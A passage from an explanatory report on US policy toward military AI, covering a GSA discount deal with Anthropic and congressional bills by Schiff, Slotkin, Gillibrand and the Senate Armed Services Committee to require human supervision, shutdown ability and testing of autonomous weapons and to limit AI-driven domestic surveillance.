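Eight days later, the GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Agencies that pay for Claude by the amount of text it processes get a 40 percent discount, with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

### What Congress has proposed

Congress could put the limits in law, which both sides say they want. Every supplier's contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, without any company having to insist on it.

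Several Democratic senators have tried to set limits through legislation. Adam Schiff was drafting limits on the use of AI in weapons and surveillance by 11 March, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The same month, Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which her office says would require human involvement in lethal autonomous strikes and prohibit using AI to spy on Americans. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

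The bills also contain qualifications. Slotkin's would allow autonomous weapons to kill with "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision," which is close to the Pentagon's existing standard. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to say the legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a more concrete test, a "five-second rule," because a person with less than five seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends.

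The proposal that got furthest by the summer was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. Slotkin saw its AI limits as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Liang reports that the text would require human operators to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene and shut them down. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon's testing office would check that they work in realistic conditions. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

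The committee's approach addresses Anthropic's concern about reliability better than its concern about privacy. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, and Anthropic might do the same if they worked well enough. The committee's rules on testing and shutdown address the danger of error, but its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The testing requirement may also be hard to meet, because the Pentagon had asked to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

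The House committee's version asks the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves it more discretion over the details. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate language. None of the proposals Liang describes would change Section 3252 or Section 4713, so even if Congress adopted the Senate's limits, the defense secretary could still try to designate a supplier that asked for stricter ones.
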